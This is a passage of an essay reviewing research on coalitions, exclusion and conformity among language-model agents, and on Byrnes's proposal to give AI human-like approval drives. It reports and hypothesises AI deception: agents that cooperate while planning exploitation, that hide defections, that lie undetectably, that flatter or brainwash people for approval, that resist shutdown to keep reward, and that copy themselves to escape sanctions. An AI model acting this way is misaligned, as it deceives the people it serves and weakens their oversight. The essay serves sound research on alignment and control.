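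Auditors can also read the reasons that language-model agents write down before acting. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' moves, stated reasons and messages in 24 games that mix cooperation with conflict, using eleven models and 50 people. Fixed rules score the moves, and another language model assesses the reasons and messages. This can reveal an agent that cooperates while planning to exploit its partner later, which a count of cooperative moves would not show.

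However, a mismatch between the scores does not prove deceit. In the hardest games, the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94 out of 100 for reasoning but 58 for communication, while people scored 78 and 85. The scores largely measure how well an agent reasons and communicates, so the model may have just communicated badly. An auditor looking for hidden defection would have to compare what the agent planned with what it said and did. Xie and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision.

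Someone who read only the agents' plans or only their messages would miss much of the deception in Shi and colleagues' settlement game. Agents with a shared goal mostly made honest plans and then sent inaccurate messages, while competing agents planned to withhold information and sent nothing that looked false. The researchers could identify both kinds of deception because the simulation kept a complete log of what each agent had seen, which a marketplace that relies on reviews usually lacks.

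## Coalitions and the exclusion of cooperators

A false accusation works only because the group wants to punish defectors. A majority can also expel an agent that everyone knows is honest, if its members would rather divide the group's resources among fewer agents.

Suppose a group of five agents receives a fixed income of 60 points a round, each agent contributes another 8, and they split the total equally. The total is 100, so each agent gets 20. If the group expels one of them, the total falls to 92, but the other four get 23 each. They each gain 3 points a round by expelling an agent that did everything the group asked of it.

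In most of the experiments so far, agents lost partners or membership because they had defected, so an agent could stay safe by cooperating. When a majority profits by expelling contributors, an agent is safe only if it belongs to the majority, whatever the majority wants. Contributing still gives an agent some protection, because the other four members would each gain 4.6 points by expelling a free rider and only 2.6 by expelling a contributor. But a free rider with two loyal allies has three of the five votes, and those three can expel a contributor instead.

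### Who gains by expelling a contributor?

If a group of n members earns V(n) in total and shares it equally, the others gain by expelling a member when

V(n) − V(n − 1) < V(n)/n

The left side is what the member adds to the total, and the right side is the share it takes. In the example these are 8 and 20. An agent would have to contribute 23 points, nearly three times as much as each of the others, before they stopped gaining by expelling it. The result is different if the group earns its income in another way:

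| Source of income | Share with five members | Share with four | Effect of expelling a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 60, plus 8 from each member | 20 | 23 | The others gain 3 |
| 8 from each member and nothing fixed | 8 | 8 | No change |
| Each member produces 2 points for every member present | 10 | 8 | The others lose 2 |

With a fixed income of F points, expelling one of n equal contributors gives each of the others an extra F/(n(n − 1)) points. The temptation to expel someone would therefore be the same if all the members contributed twice as much. The gain shrinks quickly as the group grows. If twenty agents shared the fixed 60 points, expelling one would give each of the others only 0.16 points more.

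In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' study, the student groups that voted on expulsion never faced this temptation. Their common pot had no fixed part, and everyone who stayed lost money when a contributor left. These groups expelled only low contributors, but that is therefore weak evidence about groups that divide a fixed stock.

Members of the majority may not be safe for long either. In the example, each member's share rises from 23 points in a group of four to 28 in a group of three and 38 in a group of two. Suppose an expulsion needs more than half of the votes and an expelled agent gets nothing. Once three agents are left, two of them can gain 10 points each by expelling the third. Expelling anyone from a group of four takes three votes, so each of the three voters has to consider who will be next. An agent that expects to be next should refuse, because it would lose its 23 points, and its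 fear of exclusion then protects a cooperator. But if all three think they are equally likely to be next, each expects an average of 25.3 points from a two-in-three chance of 38. That is more than 23, so they go ahead with the expulsion.

All this weakens the link between exclusion and cooperation. An agent that keeps its 8 points gains 6.4, because its share of the total falls by only 1.6. If exclusion would lose it 64 points, it has reason to contribute only if keeping the 8 makes exclusion at least 10 percentage points more likely. When votes depend on alliances, not conduct, keeping the points doesn't change the risk, so no penalty is harsh enough to make the agent contribute. It would still lose a lot if excluded, but it can protect itself better by finding allies.

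### Games in which somebody has to go

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had language models play a game based on the television competition *Survivor*. Seven players with anonymised names go through five rounds of elimination. In each round, every player picks another for a private talk, all of them make a pitch to stay, and then they vote in secret. The player with the most votes leaves. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 did best, winning 68 of its 152 games, when an average player would have won about 22.

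One published game went much like the five-agent example. By the third round five players were left, whom I will call by their initials, P, X, Z, Q and F.

X and P had promised not to vote for each other, and so had X and Z. Q told the group that P and X were using identical phrases and must be coordinating. P, X and Z then voted Q out, and all three gave that accusation as a reason. P did so even though Q had said the two of them had agreed not to vote for each other. F, who had found Q's point compelling, was voted out next. Then P and X voted out Z, X's ally since the first round, and P won the final. Q seems to have been voted out for describing a coalition fairly accurately, though one game can't show how often this happens.

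The jury gives players a reason to treat each other better. Suppose betraying an ally raises a player's chance of reaching the final from 40% to 60%. If the last two players shared the prize, betrayal would be the better choice. But if the ally's resentment cuts the player's chance of winning the final from 50% to 30%, the player wins the game 18% of the time after a betrayal and 20% of the time after staying loyal. In an ordinary group, expelled members have no further say, so the majority can ignore them.

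This restraint has limits, because a player needs only three of the five jurors and can make enemies of the other two. Secret ballots also let a player vote against an ally and deny having done so. Jurors can also reward things other than good conduct. When the finalists came from different providers, jurors from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than other jurors were. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no detectable preference. Since the names were anonymised, the jurors may have been responding to a familiar style of writing.

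Honest players can also lose when they have most of the votes. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) tested this with ten agents, three of them traitors who knew each other and were told to deceive. The seven faithful agents knew only how many traitors there were. Each night the traitors removed a faithful agent, and each day all the survivors talked and voted somebody out. The traitors won once they made up at least half of the survivors.

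When GPT-4o played every role, 93% of the traitors survived and only 10% of the faithful agents' votes went to traitors. A faithful agent voting at random on the first day would have picked a traitor 37.5% of the time, so these agents did far worse than chance. With GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, about 55% of the faithful agents' votes went to traitors and a third of the traitors survived. The player with the most votes had to leave the game, so the traitors benefited from always voting together, while the faithful often split their votes. Curvo ran only ten games per model, presents them as a proof of concept, and used models that are now old.

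Coalitions can form even when no agent gains from them. In the exclusion game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, agents succeed or fail as a group, and an agent loses nothing by being voted out. The researchers mixed models from up to five families and had each agent tell two others how it had voted. They looked for blocs of agents that followed each other's votes and scored how well these blocs matched the model families, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

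Without labels, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. When agents could see each other's family, the scores rose to between 0.55 and 0.76. When the labels were shuffled to show false families, agents formed blocs that mostly followed the false labels. Meaningless colour labels divided the agents at least as sharply. With twelve agents, showing the true families cut the success rate by 39%, probably because removing an agent required about two-thirds of the votes, more than any one family had.

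The researchers recommend hiding such labels from the agents. That conflicts with one remedy for false identities, showing agents which others have the same owner. A platform could avoid the conflict by checking ownership itself and keeping the labels out of the agents' prompts.

All three games are seriously limited as evidence about exclusion because their rules require players to keep removing each other, even if they would rather remove nobody. The games show how well models form coalitions, persuade and deceive, but not whether they would expel a cooperator if they could leave the group as it was. Murphy adds that the models received no reward for winning and might behave differently if more were at stake.

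The five-agent example would make a better test if agents could also vote to expel nobody. An experimenter could run it with and without the fixed 60 points, and with and without group labels. Agents calculating their own gain would expel contributors only when the fixed income made expulsion profitable. If agents expelled members of the other group even when this lost them points, the labels would be the more likely cause.

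### Judged by their group

Agents can also exclude cooperators without plotting against them. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained reinforcement learners to choose partners for boat races. Each boat needed two rowers, and an agent that rowed properly lost points if its partner didn't. Every agent was purple or teal and had a badge that identified it individually. In some training populations, most agents of one colour cooperated and most of the other colour defected. The researchers then tested the learners among new partners whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour.

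The learners had good reason to consider more than colour when choosing partners. Suppose half of the possible partners cooperate, and an agent earns 3 points for each race with a cooperator and nothing for a race with a defector. Over eight races, an agent that always keeps its first partner earns an average of 12 points. An agent that leaves defectors averages 21, and one that also watches how everyone else rows averages 22.5.

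The researchers scored each learner's choices. Positive scores meant that it chose more by colour than by conduct, and scores between −10 and 10 were consistent with choosing at random. These were the average scores in the last race:

| | Two races | Eight races |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without memory | 21.4 | 13.2 |
| Agents with memory | 14.1 | 4.6 |

Memory and experience reduced the bias, but all the learning methods produced substantial discrimination in agents from heavily biased populations. A teal cooperator could lose partners because of what other teal agents had done. It would have lost them whether or not it cooperated, so the threat of exclusion gave it no reason to cooperate.

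This can make a stereotype come true. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024), a learning program predicted whether each agent would have wood or stone to sell. It learned each group's usual skill before it learned individuals' skills, and the agents began to change their behaviour to match its predictions. The program based its predictions about members of the minority mostly on their own skills in a population of 100, but almost entirely on their group in a population of 600, where individuals took longer to learn about.

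Language models favour their own groups too, but Chen found that this depends on what they have seen their group do. Before dividing ten points, some of which it could keep, each agent read a scripted history of how members of both groups had treated insiders and outsiders. The table gives the range across fifteen OpenAI models:

| What the agent had seen | Points for its own group's member, minus points for the other's |
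|---|---|
| Each group favoured its own members | 1.1 to 9.0 |
| Everyone divided points equally | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| Its own group favoured the other group | −9.0 to −0.8 |

The models copied whatever custom they saw. GPT-6 Astra seemed impartial when agents created their own history, because it opened with equal splits and so saw only equal splits. But after reading about groups that favoured themselves, it gave its own group's member 5.6 points more. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but gave its own group's member only 0.8 points more after seeing favouritism.

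A record of generosity can protect an agent from being excluded as an outsider. Chen had agents choose between an insider who had been stingy to them and an outsider who had been generous. With the group labels hidden, the eleven stronger models favoured the outsider and the four smallest favoured the insider. When Chen showed the labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also leaned slightly towards the insider. Strangers had no record, so agents judged them by their group label.

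Even agents' response to cheating depended partly on their group. When a member of the agent's group cheated, agents running on fourteen of the fifteen models almost always paid a point to disavow the cheating. If the rest of the group excused it, however, only 44% of GPT-4.1 agents, 42% of GPT-4o agents and 8% of o3 agents still paid. When two members of an agent's own group had persecuted it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored its attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of its points. An agent that follows its group this closely could help to exclude a cooperator it has no complaint against.

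### Fear of disapproval or deference to evidence?

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In informational conformity, people agree because the others may know something they don't. In normative conformity, they agree to be accepted or to avoid rejection, which is much closer to a fear of exclusion.

Bito and colleagues found signs of both in language models. The effect of naming the ballot looks normative, because a name isn't evidence about which fruit looks better in a room. But five of the six models conformed more when their colleagues had inspected the room's walls and lighting, which is a sensible reason to defer to them. Some influences were neither sensible nor obviously social. For example, three models agreed more with a speaker whose shirt happened to be the same colour as an influential person's.

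Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used questions with right answers. Twelve open-weight models each saw seven other participants agree on a wrong one. The table shows how often the models abandoned their own judgement and adopted the wrong answer:

| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
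| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Deference to evidence can't fully explain this, because labels affected the models even when the groups were just called Blue and Green. Fear isn't a good explanation either, because the other participants were lines of text that could not react. Reasoning removed most of the difference between groups, which suggests that the difference came from a habit the models could override by thinking about the question. When an outsider gave the right answer, the models adopted their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time, so an outsider who defends a wrongly accused agent might do that agent more harm than good.

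The best evidence that agents respond to disapproval comes from comparing what they say in public and in confidence. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents debated decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. Before each public statement, an agent also gave an answer that it was told the other would never see. The agent's public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time when the two had no special relationship, and about 40% of the time when the agent had something to lose by disagreeing or something to gain by agreeing. Under those incentives, the figure was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

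The agent had the same information for both answers, so it was not deferring to better evidence. Some agents said in confidence that they had given way because of a risk to their career. But a language model has no career, and a convincing portrayal of a junior colleague would include that worry. The researchers don't treat the confidential answers as the models' true beliefs. Fear also fits the results poorly because it concerns the future. Averaged over the ten models, positions differed more often when the prompt recalled a past relationship (46% of the time) than when it described future dependence (34%).

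Agents may also keep quiet when most of their group agrees with them. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), sixteen of twenty agents had instructions to oppose a policy privately, and the other four supported it. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not oppose the policy in the group discussion. The range was still 52% to 92% after YS removed the instruction to fit in and the claim that others supported the policy. These figures probably overstate active conformity, because YS counted neutral statements as conforming.

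A casual remark by a few peers made the agents conform about as much as an order from someone powerful did. If they had been afraid of disapproval, the order should have had more effect. They should also have spoken up on learning that they were in the majority. When YS had one agent report that 80% of the group privately opposed the policy, open opposition rose sharply in 25% of GPT-4o's discussions, compared with 64% when the agent said only that several people shared its concerns. Kimi-K2.7 never responded to either message.

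Imitation explains these results better than fear does. Anagnou and Salge point out that human communities reward conformity and punish dissent, but nobody in the simulated groups could do either. They also cite an earlier experiment in which further training to follow instructions reduced conformity, which suggests that the tendency came from human writing. They propose putting the same models in groups whose members can reward or punish disagreement, and then removing that power. If the agents conformed just as much afterwards, the threat of punishment would not explain their conformity.

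Public conformity, whatever its cause, could lead a group to expel a cooperator whom most members would privately prefer to keep. Secret ballots might reduce that risk, but they also make it easier for an agent to betray an ally.

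## Whether to build a desire for acceptance into AI

Agents that conform because they calculate or imitate may not conform for long. A calculating agent will defect once it has nothing to lose from exclusion, and an imitating one may behave differently when the prompt changes. To create a more dependable motive, a designer could write a desire for acceptance into the agent's reward function, so that the agent seeks acceptance for its own sake.

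Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has spent years on a version of this idea. He has in mind a hypothetical AI that learns as a human brain does, by reinforcement learning with a model of the world, and that can do whatever people can. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, supposes that somebody has already built such an AI, that it lies and cheats whenever this brings reward, and that other groups will have their own within a year or two. What reward function should its programmers write? (Byrnes doesn't expect language models to develop into an AI of this kind, which other researchers dispute.)

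### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks that part of the human brain's reward function responds to other people's feelings. How it responds depends on whether you see the other person as a friend and on whether they are thinking about you:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good if they are pleased with you and bad if they are not |
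| You see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: it feels good to upset them |

He would leave the bottom row out of an AI, perhaps by programming it to see everyone as a friend.

These rewards can come from merely thinking about someone. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, illustrates this with the fear of a spider. A person who sees a big spider and then shuts their eyes still doesn't feel safe, although the brain cannot directly detect a spider that is out of sight. The thought of the spider is similar enough to the sight of it to trigger the same fear. In the same way, a person can feel hurt when they imagine a friend's disapproval, even if the friend is far away and doesn't know what happened.

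Approval reward leads people to seek status and credit, and to feel pride when they imagine how they look to those they admire. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) suggests that this happens thousands of times a day. Someone who returns a lost wallet unseen may get a small reward from picturing what their friends would think. After enough of these moments, they want to be honest and not just to look honest.

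Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose programmer secretly presses a reward button when they notice it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and to deceive them when that works better. The button rewards the robot for what it appears to do, whereas approval reward depends on what a person is thinking.

A simple bonus for each round of membership has the same weakness as the button. In the earlier example, defecting gains an agent 2 points, hiding the defection loses it 0.5, and the others detect 80% of open defections but only 10% of hidden ones. Suppose that an excluded agent loses only the bonus, b, and otherwise earns as many points as a member. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total loss from exclusion is 9b. The agent then defects openly if there is no bonus, hides its defections if the bonus is between about 0.08 and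 1.67 points a round, and is honest only if the bonus is larger. By contrast, a reward function that took away more than 2 points whenever the agent knew it was defecting would keep it honest even if nobody could ever find out.

Sympathy reward would not be enough without approval reward, which Byrnes relies on to make the AI respect people's preferences. He fears that a powerful AI with sympathy reward alone might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them, because it would care about how people felt and not about what they wanted. Sympathy can also make people look away from suffering, because that relieves their own distress, just as helping would.

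Neither reward is quite a fear of exclusion. Byrnes regards loneliness as a separate drive and sees no use for it in making AI safe. An agent with approval reward would presumably mind exclusion mainly as a sign of people's disapproval.

### What the proposal assumes

The case for building in such a drive rests on four premises:

1. People keep norms partly because of a drive like this, and not only because breaking norms has a price.
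2. Programmers could reproduce the drive in a reward function.
3. The drive would keep working when nobody could punish the AI.
4. The AI would want the approval of the right people.

If all of these are true, an AI could remain trustworthy even after it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. None of the kinds of avoidance that agents learn from losing points could achieve that.

### Do people have such a drive?

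Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself. In support, he notes that a corrupt country doesn't become as well governed as Switzerland just by adopting a good constitution. Some of the experiments also fit this view. Students paid to vote out free riders when they could expect no money in return, and exclusion from Cyberball hurt people even when catching the ball cost them money.

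Other experiments suggest that the drive is easy to switch off. Students who could vote to expel each other contributed far less once no votes remained, and about 40% of those who could buy a false reputation did so regularly. They were playing anonymously for small sums, and few people feel ashamed of playing a game to win. Still, if human pride stops restraining people so easily in a laboratory, a designer can't assume that a copy of it would restrain an AI in every situation the AI might regard as a game.

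*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) explains norms without any special drive. It suggests that people mostly do what fits the situation, by completing patterns they have learned from others, much as a language model continues a text. Approval and disapproval shape those patterns. The paper objects that theories based on a desire for status don't explain where that desire comes from or in which situations it operates.

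This objection also has some force against Byrnes. He does propose a mechanism, a few groups of cells deep in the brain, but those cells are still hypothetical. If Leibo and colleagues are right, an AI could acquire norms by imitating people, and programmers wouldn't need to build in a drive. But they also report that a user can often get a language model to drop its values just by asking. People are much harder to talk out of their conscience, which is a reason to want something deeper than imitation.

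### Could programmers reproduce it?

The program would need to recognise human emotions, notice when the AI was thinking about a person's feelings, and convert those feelings into reward. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video until it forms its own concepts of human emotions. Programmers would then find those concepts inside the network and label them. After that, the AI would solve problems for people, who would tell it when they were pleased.

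Nobody yet knows how to build a desire for acceptance into AI. Byrnes says that the reward functions in published research almost never depend on what an agent is thinking, and that he hasn't figured out every detail of how approval reward works in people. An AI would also lack a human body and childhood, so the same reward might produce a different character.

Even accurate labels might not stay accurate. Suppose the programmers have labelled the AI's concept of a pleased person. If they keep updating the label from new examples, the AI may eventually find situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the label applies but nobody is pleased in the sense the programmers intended. If they stop updating it, the AI's understanding of the world will change until the label no longer means what it did. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept. He leans towards continued updating, mainly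 because people already live with that problem.

The drive might also lead an AI to want the wrong thing. An AI that wants a supervisor's approval will learn from the times it gets that approval, which always involve pleasing the supervisor but don't always involve honesty. Byrnes thinks an AI would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, and would end up with an ordinary desire for status.

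He therefore prefers a less direct route, which he illustrates with a wine lover called Bob. Bob might become proud of knowing about wine because people he admires know about it. But he might also love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and only then take pride in his knowledge. Similarly, an AI that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who tell the truth, and then take pride in telling it. Byrnes admits that he would never have thought of this design without the human example. His account of Bob is a hypothesis about how one kind of person develops, and no one has tried the design on a machine.

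### Would it last if nobody could punish the AI?

An AI far more capable than people might do as well alone as among them, and people might be unable to catch it cheating. If it had learned to avoid exclusion because exclusion left it worse off, nothing would then sustain that avoidance. Even a large bonus for membership would not deter cheating if the AI could cheat without ever losing its place.

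Byrnes wavered on whether approval reward would do better, and he presents the dispute as an argument between a pessimist on one shoulder and an optimist on the other.

The pessimist argues from Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because that could happen even if it probably won't. A sufficiently capable AI could come up with lies that nobody could conceivably discover, so nothing would hold it back. The pessimist concludes that approval reward produces cooperation only among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other.

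The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who could never catch them, such as a cartoon character. People don't try to brainwash the character into liking them, so their motive must concern what sort of person they are. An AI could have the same motive.

The pessimist doubts that such pride survives without occasional real approval and a real risk of discovery, because people start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that even if human pride does need real approval and a risk of discovery, programmers might be able to change whatever makes them necessary. The pessimist suspects that they couldn't, for the same reason that labels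 lose their meaning when nobody updates them.

Finally, the optimist looks at Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is sure he is right, he openly disagrees with people who he knows will think less of him for it. Somebody who simply feared disapproval would worry less about the lie and keep the disagreement to himself. The optimist concludes that Byrnes cares about living up to his image of himself as honest and correct. The optimist agrees that an AI that was merely afraid of getting caught would be very dangerous, because it would wait until it had a good enough plan to get away with it.

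Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in an AI with the right design. The evidence for this limited conclusion is thin, and comes largely from the introspection of one man who describes himself as more scrupulous than average. Powerful people are a better test, but Byrnes notes that even Lee did not have absolute power.

People can also change whose approval they imagine. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, one reader describes replacing the person they had imagined with a fictional character of their own choosing. The reader then began to feel proud of selfish acts, something they had almost never felt before. This is a single anecdote, but an AI that could modify itself might make the same change much more easily.

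An experimenter could test part of this on simple agents. One population would get a bonus for membership, and a second would lose reward whenever its agents expected that people would disapprove of an action if they knew about it. The experimenter would then make every move secret. If only the second population stayed honest, that would be encouraging. But people could still switch these agents off, so the result would be little evidence of how an AI that nobody could stop would behave.

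The pessimist also worries that a strong desire for people's happiness would gradually override respect for their norms. An AI might obey every current norm while slowly shifting the norms towards a world in which everyone is drugged and content. The optimist answers that an AI that cared about norms would notice what it was doing and object. Byrnes thinks some strength of sympathy reward should be useful without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what it is.

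### Winning approval by changing people

An AI that wants admiration can try to deserve it or try to change the people whose admiration it wants. Byrnes's pessimist expects a superintelligent AI to brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they can feel more adoration than any human can today. Milder manipulation doesn't require superintelligence. An AI that wants immediate approval has a reason to flatter people, and one that wants approval eventually has time to change what they approve of.

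Pride in its own conduct would help, since an AI can't improve that conduct by altering somebody else's brain. But Byrnes accepts that approval reward also produces a desire to impress real people in the future, which gives an AI a reason to seek control over them. He doesn't want to remove this desire completely, because he thinks it also encourages fairness towards people. The design therefore depends on balancing two motives that come from the same reward, and nobody has shown how to do that.

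People could also manipulate the AI. As *Social drives 1* points out, if somebody cares about your feelings, you can influence them by what you feel or pretend to feel. A supplier could act hurt to get a better price from an AI purchasing agent that dreaded disapproval. A group could get more by threatening to exclude the agent, even if being excluded wouldn't harm the agent's owner.

### Whose approval?

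Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company alongside four others. The four are secretly taking commissions from suppliers and will shun any agent that tells the human manager. If our agent keeps quiet, the other agents approve of it, and so does the manager, who doesn't know about the commissions. If it reports them, it keeps the manager's approval but loses that of the other agents. Giving the manager's approval more weight doesn't affect this choice, because the agent has that approval either way.

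The agent has to care about what the manager would think if the manager knew. Suppose the opinion of each of the four other agents counts for 1 point, positive or negative, and the manager's informed opinion counts for m. Silence is worth 4 − m and reporting is worth m − 4, so the agent reports only if m is more than 4. With forty corrupt colleagues, m would have to be more than 40. Because software agents are easy to copy, corrupt agents could outweigh the manager's opinion at any fixed value of m.

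People at risk of exclusion have cheated outsiders to benefit their group, and a built-in desire for acceptance could permanently tempt an AI to do the same. In Dong and colleagues' Cyberball experiment, most of the observer agents sided with the excluders even when no reward was at stake.

The programmers could make the AI indifferent to other AIs' approval. Byrnes points out that programmers, unlike parents of teenagers, could choose whom the AI admires, by using software that recognises particular people on video. But agents often deal with each other in text, where an AI can easily pass for a person. The restriction would also remove much of the idea's original appeal, because an agent that didn't care what other agents thought would have no built-in reason to cooperate with them.

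An AI that wants human approval can also seek it from the wrong people. Leibo and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which some users deliberately trained to say offensive things. Tay had no way to judge which users were worth learning from. They also warn that groups of machines could develop their own norms and enforce them by restricting access to data, computing power or networks. If people could not sanction the machines, those norms could drift away from human values. They think a separate machine society is unlikely on Earth because human institutions are so well established, and they expect mixed institutions instead.

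Byrnes currently favours a plan in which a truth-loving AI, with something like human social drives, would study the dangers of advanced AI and explain the options to people. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that the alternatives look worse. Some of his reasons are unrelated to approval, such as the possibility that people would ignore the AI's warnings, but he also worries that a desire for approval could lead the AI to tell people what they wanted to hear. In December 2025, he told a reader that he had strong concerns that approval reward wouldn't work in an AI as capable as a person, though he had no proof that it couldn't.

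### Leaving it to institutions

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that rules for AI systems should depend entirely on formal sanctions, not on inner drives. They note that human institutions benefit from people's moral commitments, emotions and concern for their reputations, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent.

One proposal is a public system that gives every agent a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. One program compares agents' actions and messages with written rules. When it finds a violation, another program moves the offender to a worse standing, which may cost it money or restrict what it can do. Good conduct restores its earlier standing. The rules apply equally to every agent, whatever goes on inside it.

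Suspension is still a form of exclusion, but agents no longer vote on it. A majority therefore couldn't expel an honest member to share its income unless it first got control of the rules or the programs that apply them.

Pierucci and colleagues show that no agent gains by breaking a rule if the sanction is larger than the most the agent could gain from the violation. Their formula treats the sanction as certain, although they acknowledge that somebody has to detect violations, judge the evidence and impose the penalty. If agents can hide what they do, the sanction must be far larger than the gain, just as exclusion had to take away 15 points to deter a gain of 2. Agents can hide violations from formal institutions too, though these institutions may be able to pay for better monitoring.

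Other researchers want AI to join the institutions that people already have. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that human norms keep changing, so designers should build AI that can keep up with a community's shared judgements rather than try to extract people's values and embed them in a machine. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the necessary skill normative competence, which means detecting social sanctions, working out which behaviour provoked them and adjusting. Ordinary reinforcement learners have only a crude version of this skill, because they don't represent a partner's reason for leaving.

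Leibo and colleagues argue that a society needs ways to settle its members' conflicts, such as courts and legislatures, that the losers accept or cannot avoid. Its members don't need to want the same things, so an AI with odd goals could live among people much as people with odd goals do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes work on institutions that discourage and sanction unacceptable behaviour by agents, possibly through reputation and contracts. But good discipline can also serve bad ends, as in a well-run cartel. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) makes the general point that institutions which improve a group's performance don't ensure that it pursues anything desirable.

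The main objection to all these proposals is that sanctions need enforcers with enough power and reason to impose them. Byrnes asks what stops the people who count votes, carry weapons or write the tax authority's software from colluding against everyone else. He answers that most of them don't want to. If 99% of people care about norms, they can find and remove many of the rest. He expects no AI to care about norms unless it is built on human imitation or somebody gives it such a drive. Rules for AIs that don't care about norms would have to withstand every participant, including the enforcers, and he considers inventing such rules a pipe dream.

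This is too pessimistic about agents that run on computers controlled by somebody else. Their operators can cut off their tools or network access, which works whether or not the agents care about exclusion. But it works only while people keep that control. If an agent can copy itself elsewhere and earn just as much there, the sanction has no effect. Sanctions also need a target, and Leibo and colleagues mention AI tools whose owners nobody can identify. They suggest that legal personhood might give the law something to act against.

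Institutions are the better choice for agents that people can still restrain, because designers can test institutions, which don't depend on an unproven theory of the human brain. Of the two, only an inner motive could work even in principle for an AI that nobody could restrain, but nobody knows how to build one.

A much more modest drive might help institutions in the meantime. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, a small pleasure in voting out wrongdoers was enough to make members enforce the rules. A designer could give this motive to the agents that enforce rules, and specifically reward accurate judgements so that the agents don't learn to enjoy expelling the innocent. These agents might not need any spite. Byrnes thinks that an AI could stand up to bullies out of sympathy for the victims and ordinary reasoning about how to help them.

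### If the fear were felt

If designers built a desire for acceptance into an AI that could feel the prospect of exclusion as people do, they would be creating distress on purpose, possibly in millions of copies. In people, that distress is out of proportion to what they lose. Being left out of Cyberball, a simple computer ball-tossing game, upsets them within a few minutes. A company could also exploit an agent's fear of exclusion to keep it working on terms it would otherwise refuse.

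The seriousness of this objection depends partly on the design. One of Byrnes's options gives the AI human-like emotions so that it can recognise them in others. The option he leans towards only requires it to have concepts of people's emotions, although he isn't sure whether pride in honesty could develop in an AI that felt nothing. He would like to leave spite out, but worries that an AI that lacked one of the major human emotions might be worse at simulating how people feel.

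An agent that maximises reward makes the same choices whether it gains 1 point for each round inside the group or loses 1 point for each round outside, so a designer would not change its behaviour by rewarding inclusion instead of penalising exclusion. With a discount factor of 0.9, membership is worth 10 points more than exclusion in both cases. If Broekens is right that fear is the negative error an agent computes when it imagines a loss, the fear is also the same. The imagined error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 with the bonus and 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 with the penalty.

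On another view, negative reward itself causes suffering. An excluded agent would then suffer only under the penalty, and would do so every round. A designer who didn't know which view was right could choose the bonus without weakening the incentive. But the bonus would give members a reason to resist being switched off, because they would lose future rewards. Short exclusions with a clear way to rejoin would reduce the possible harm on either view.
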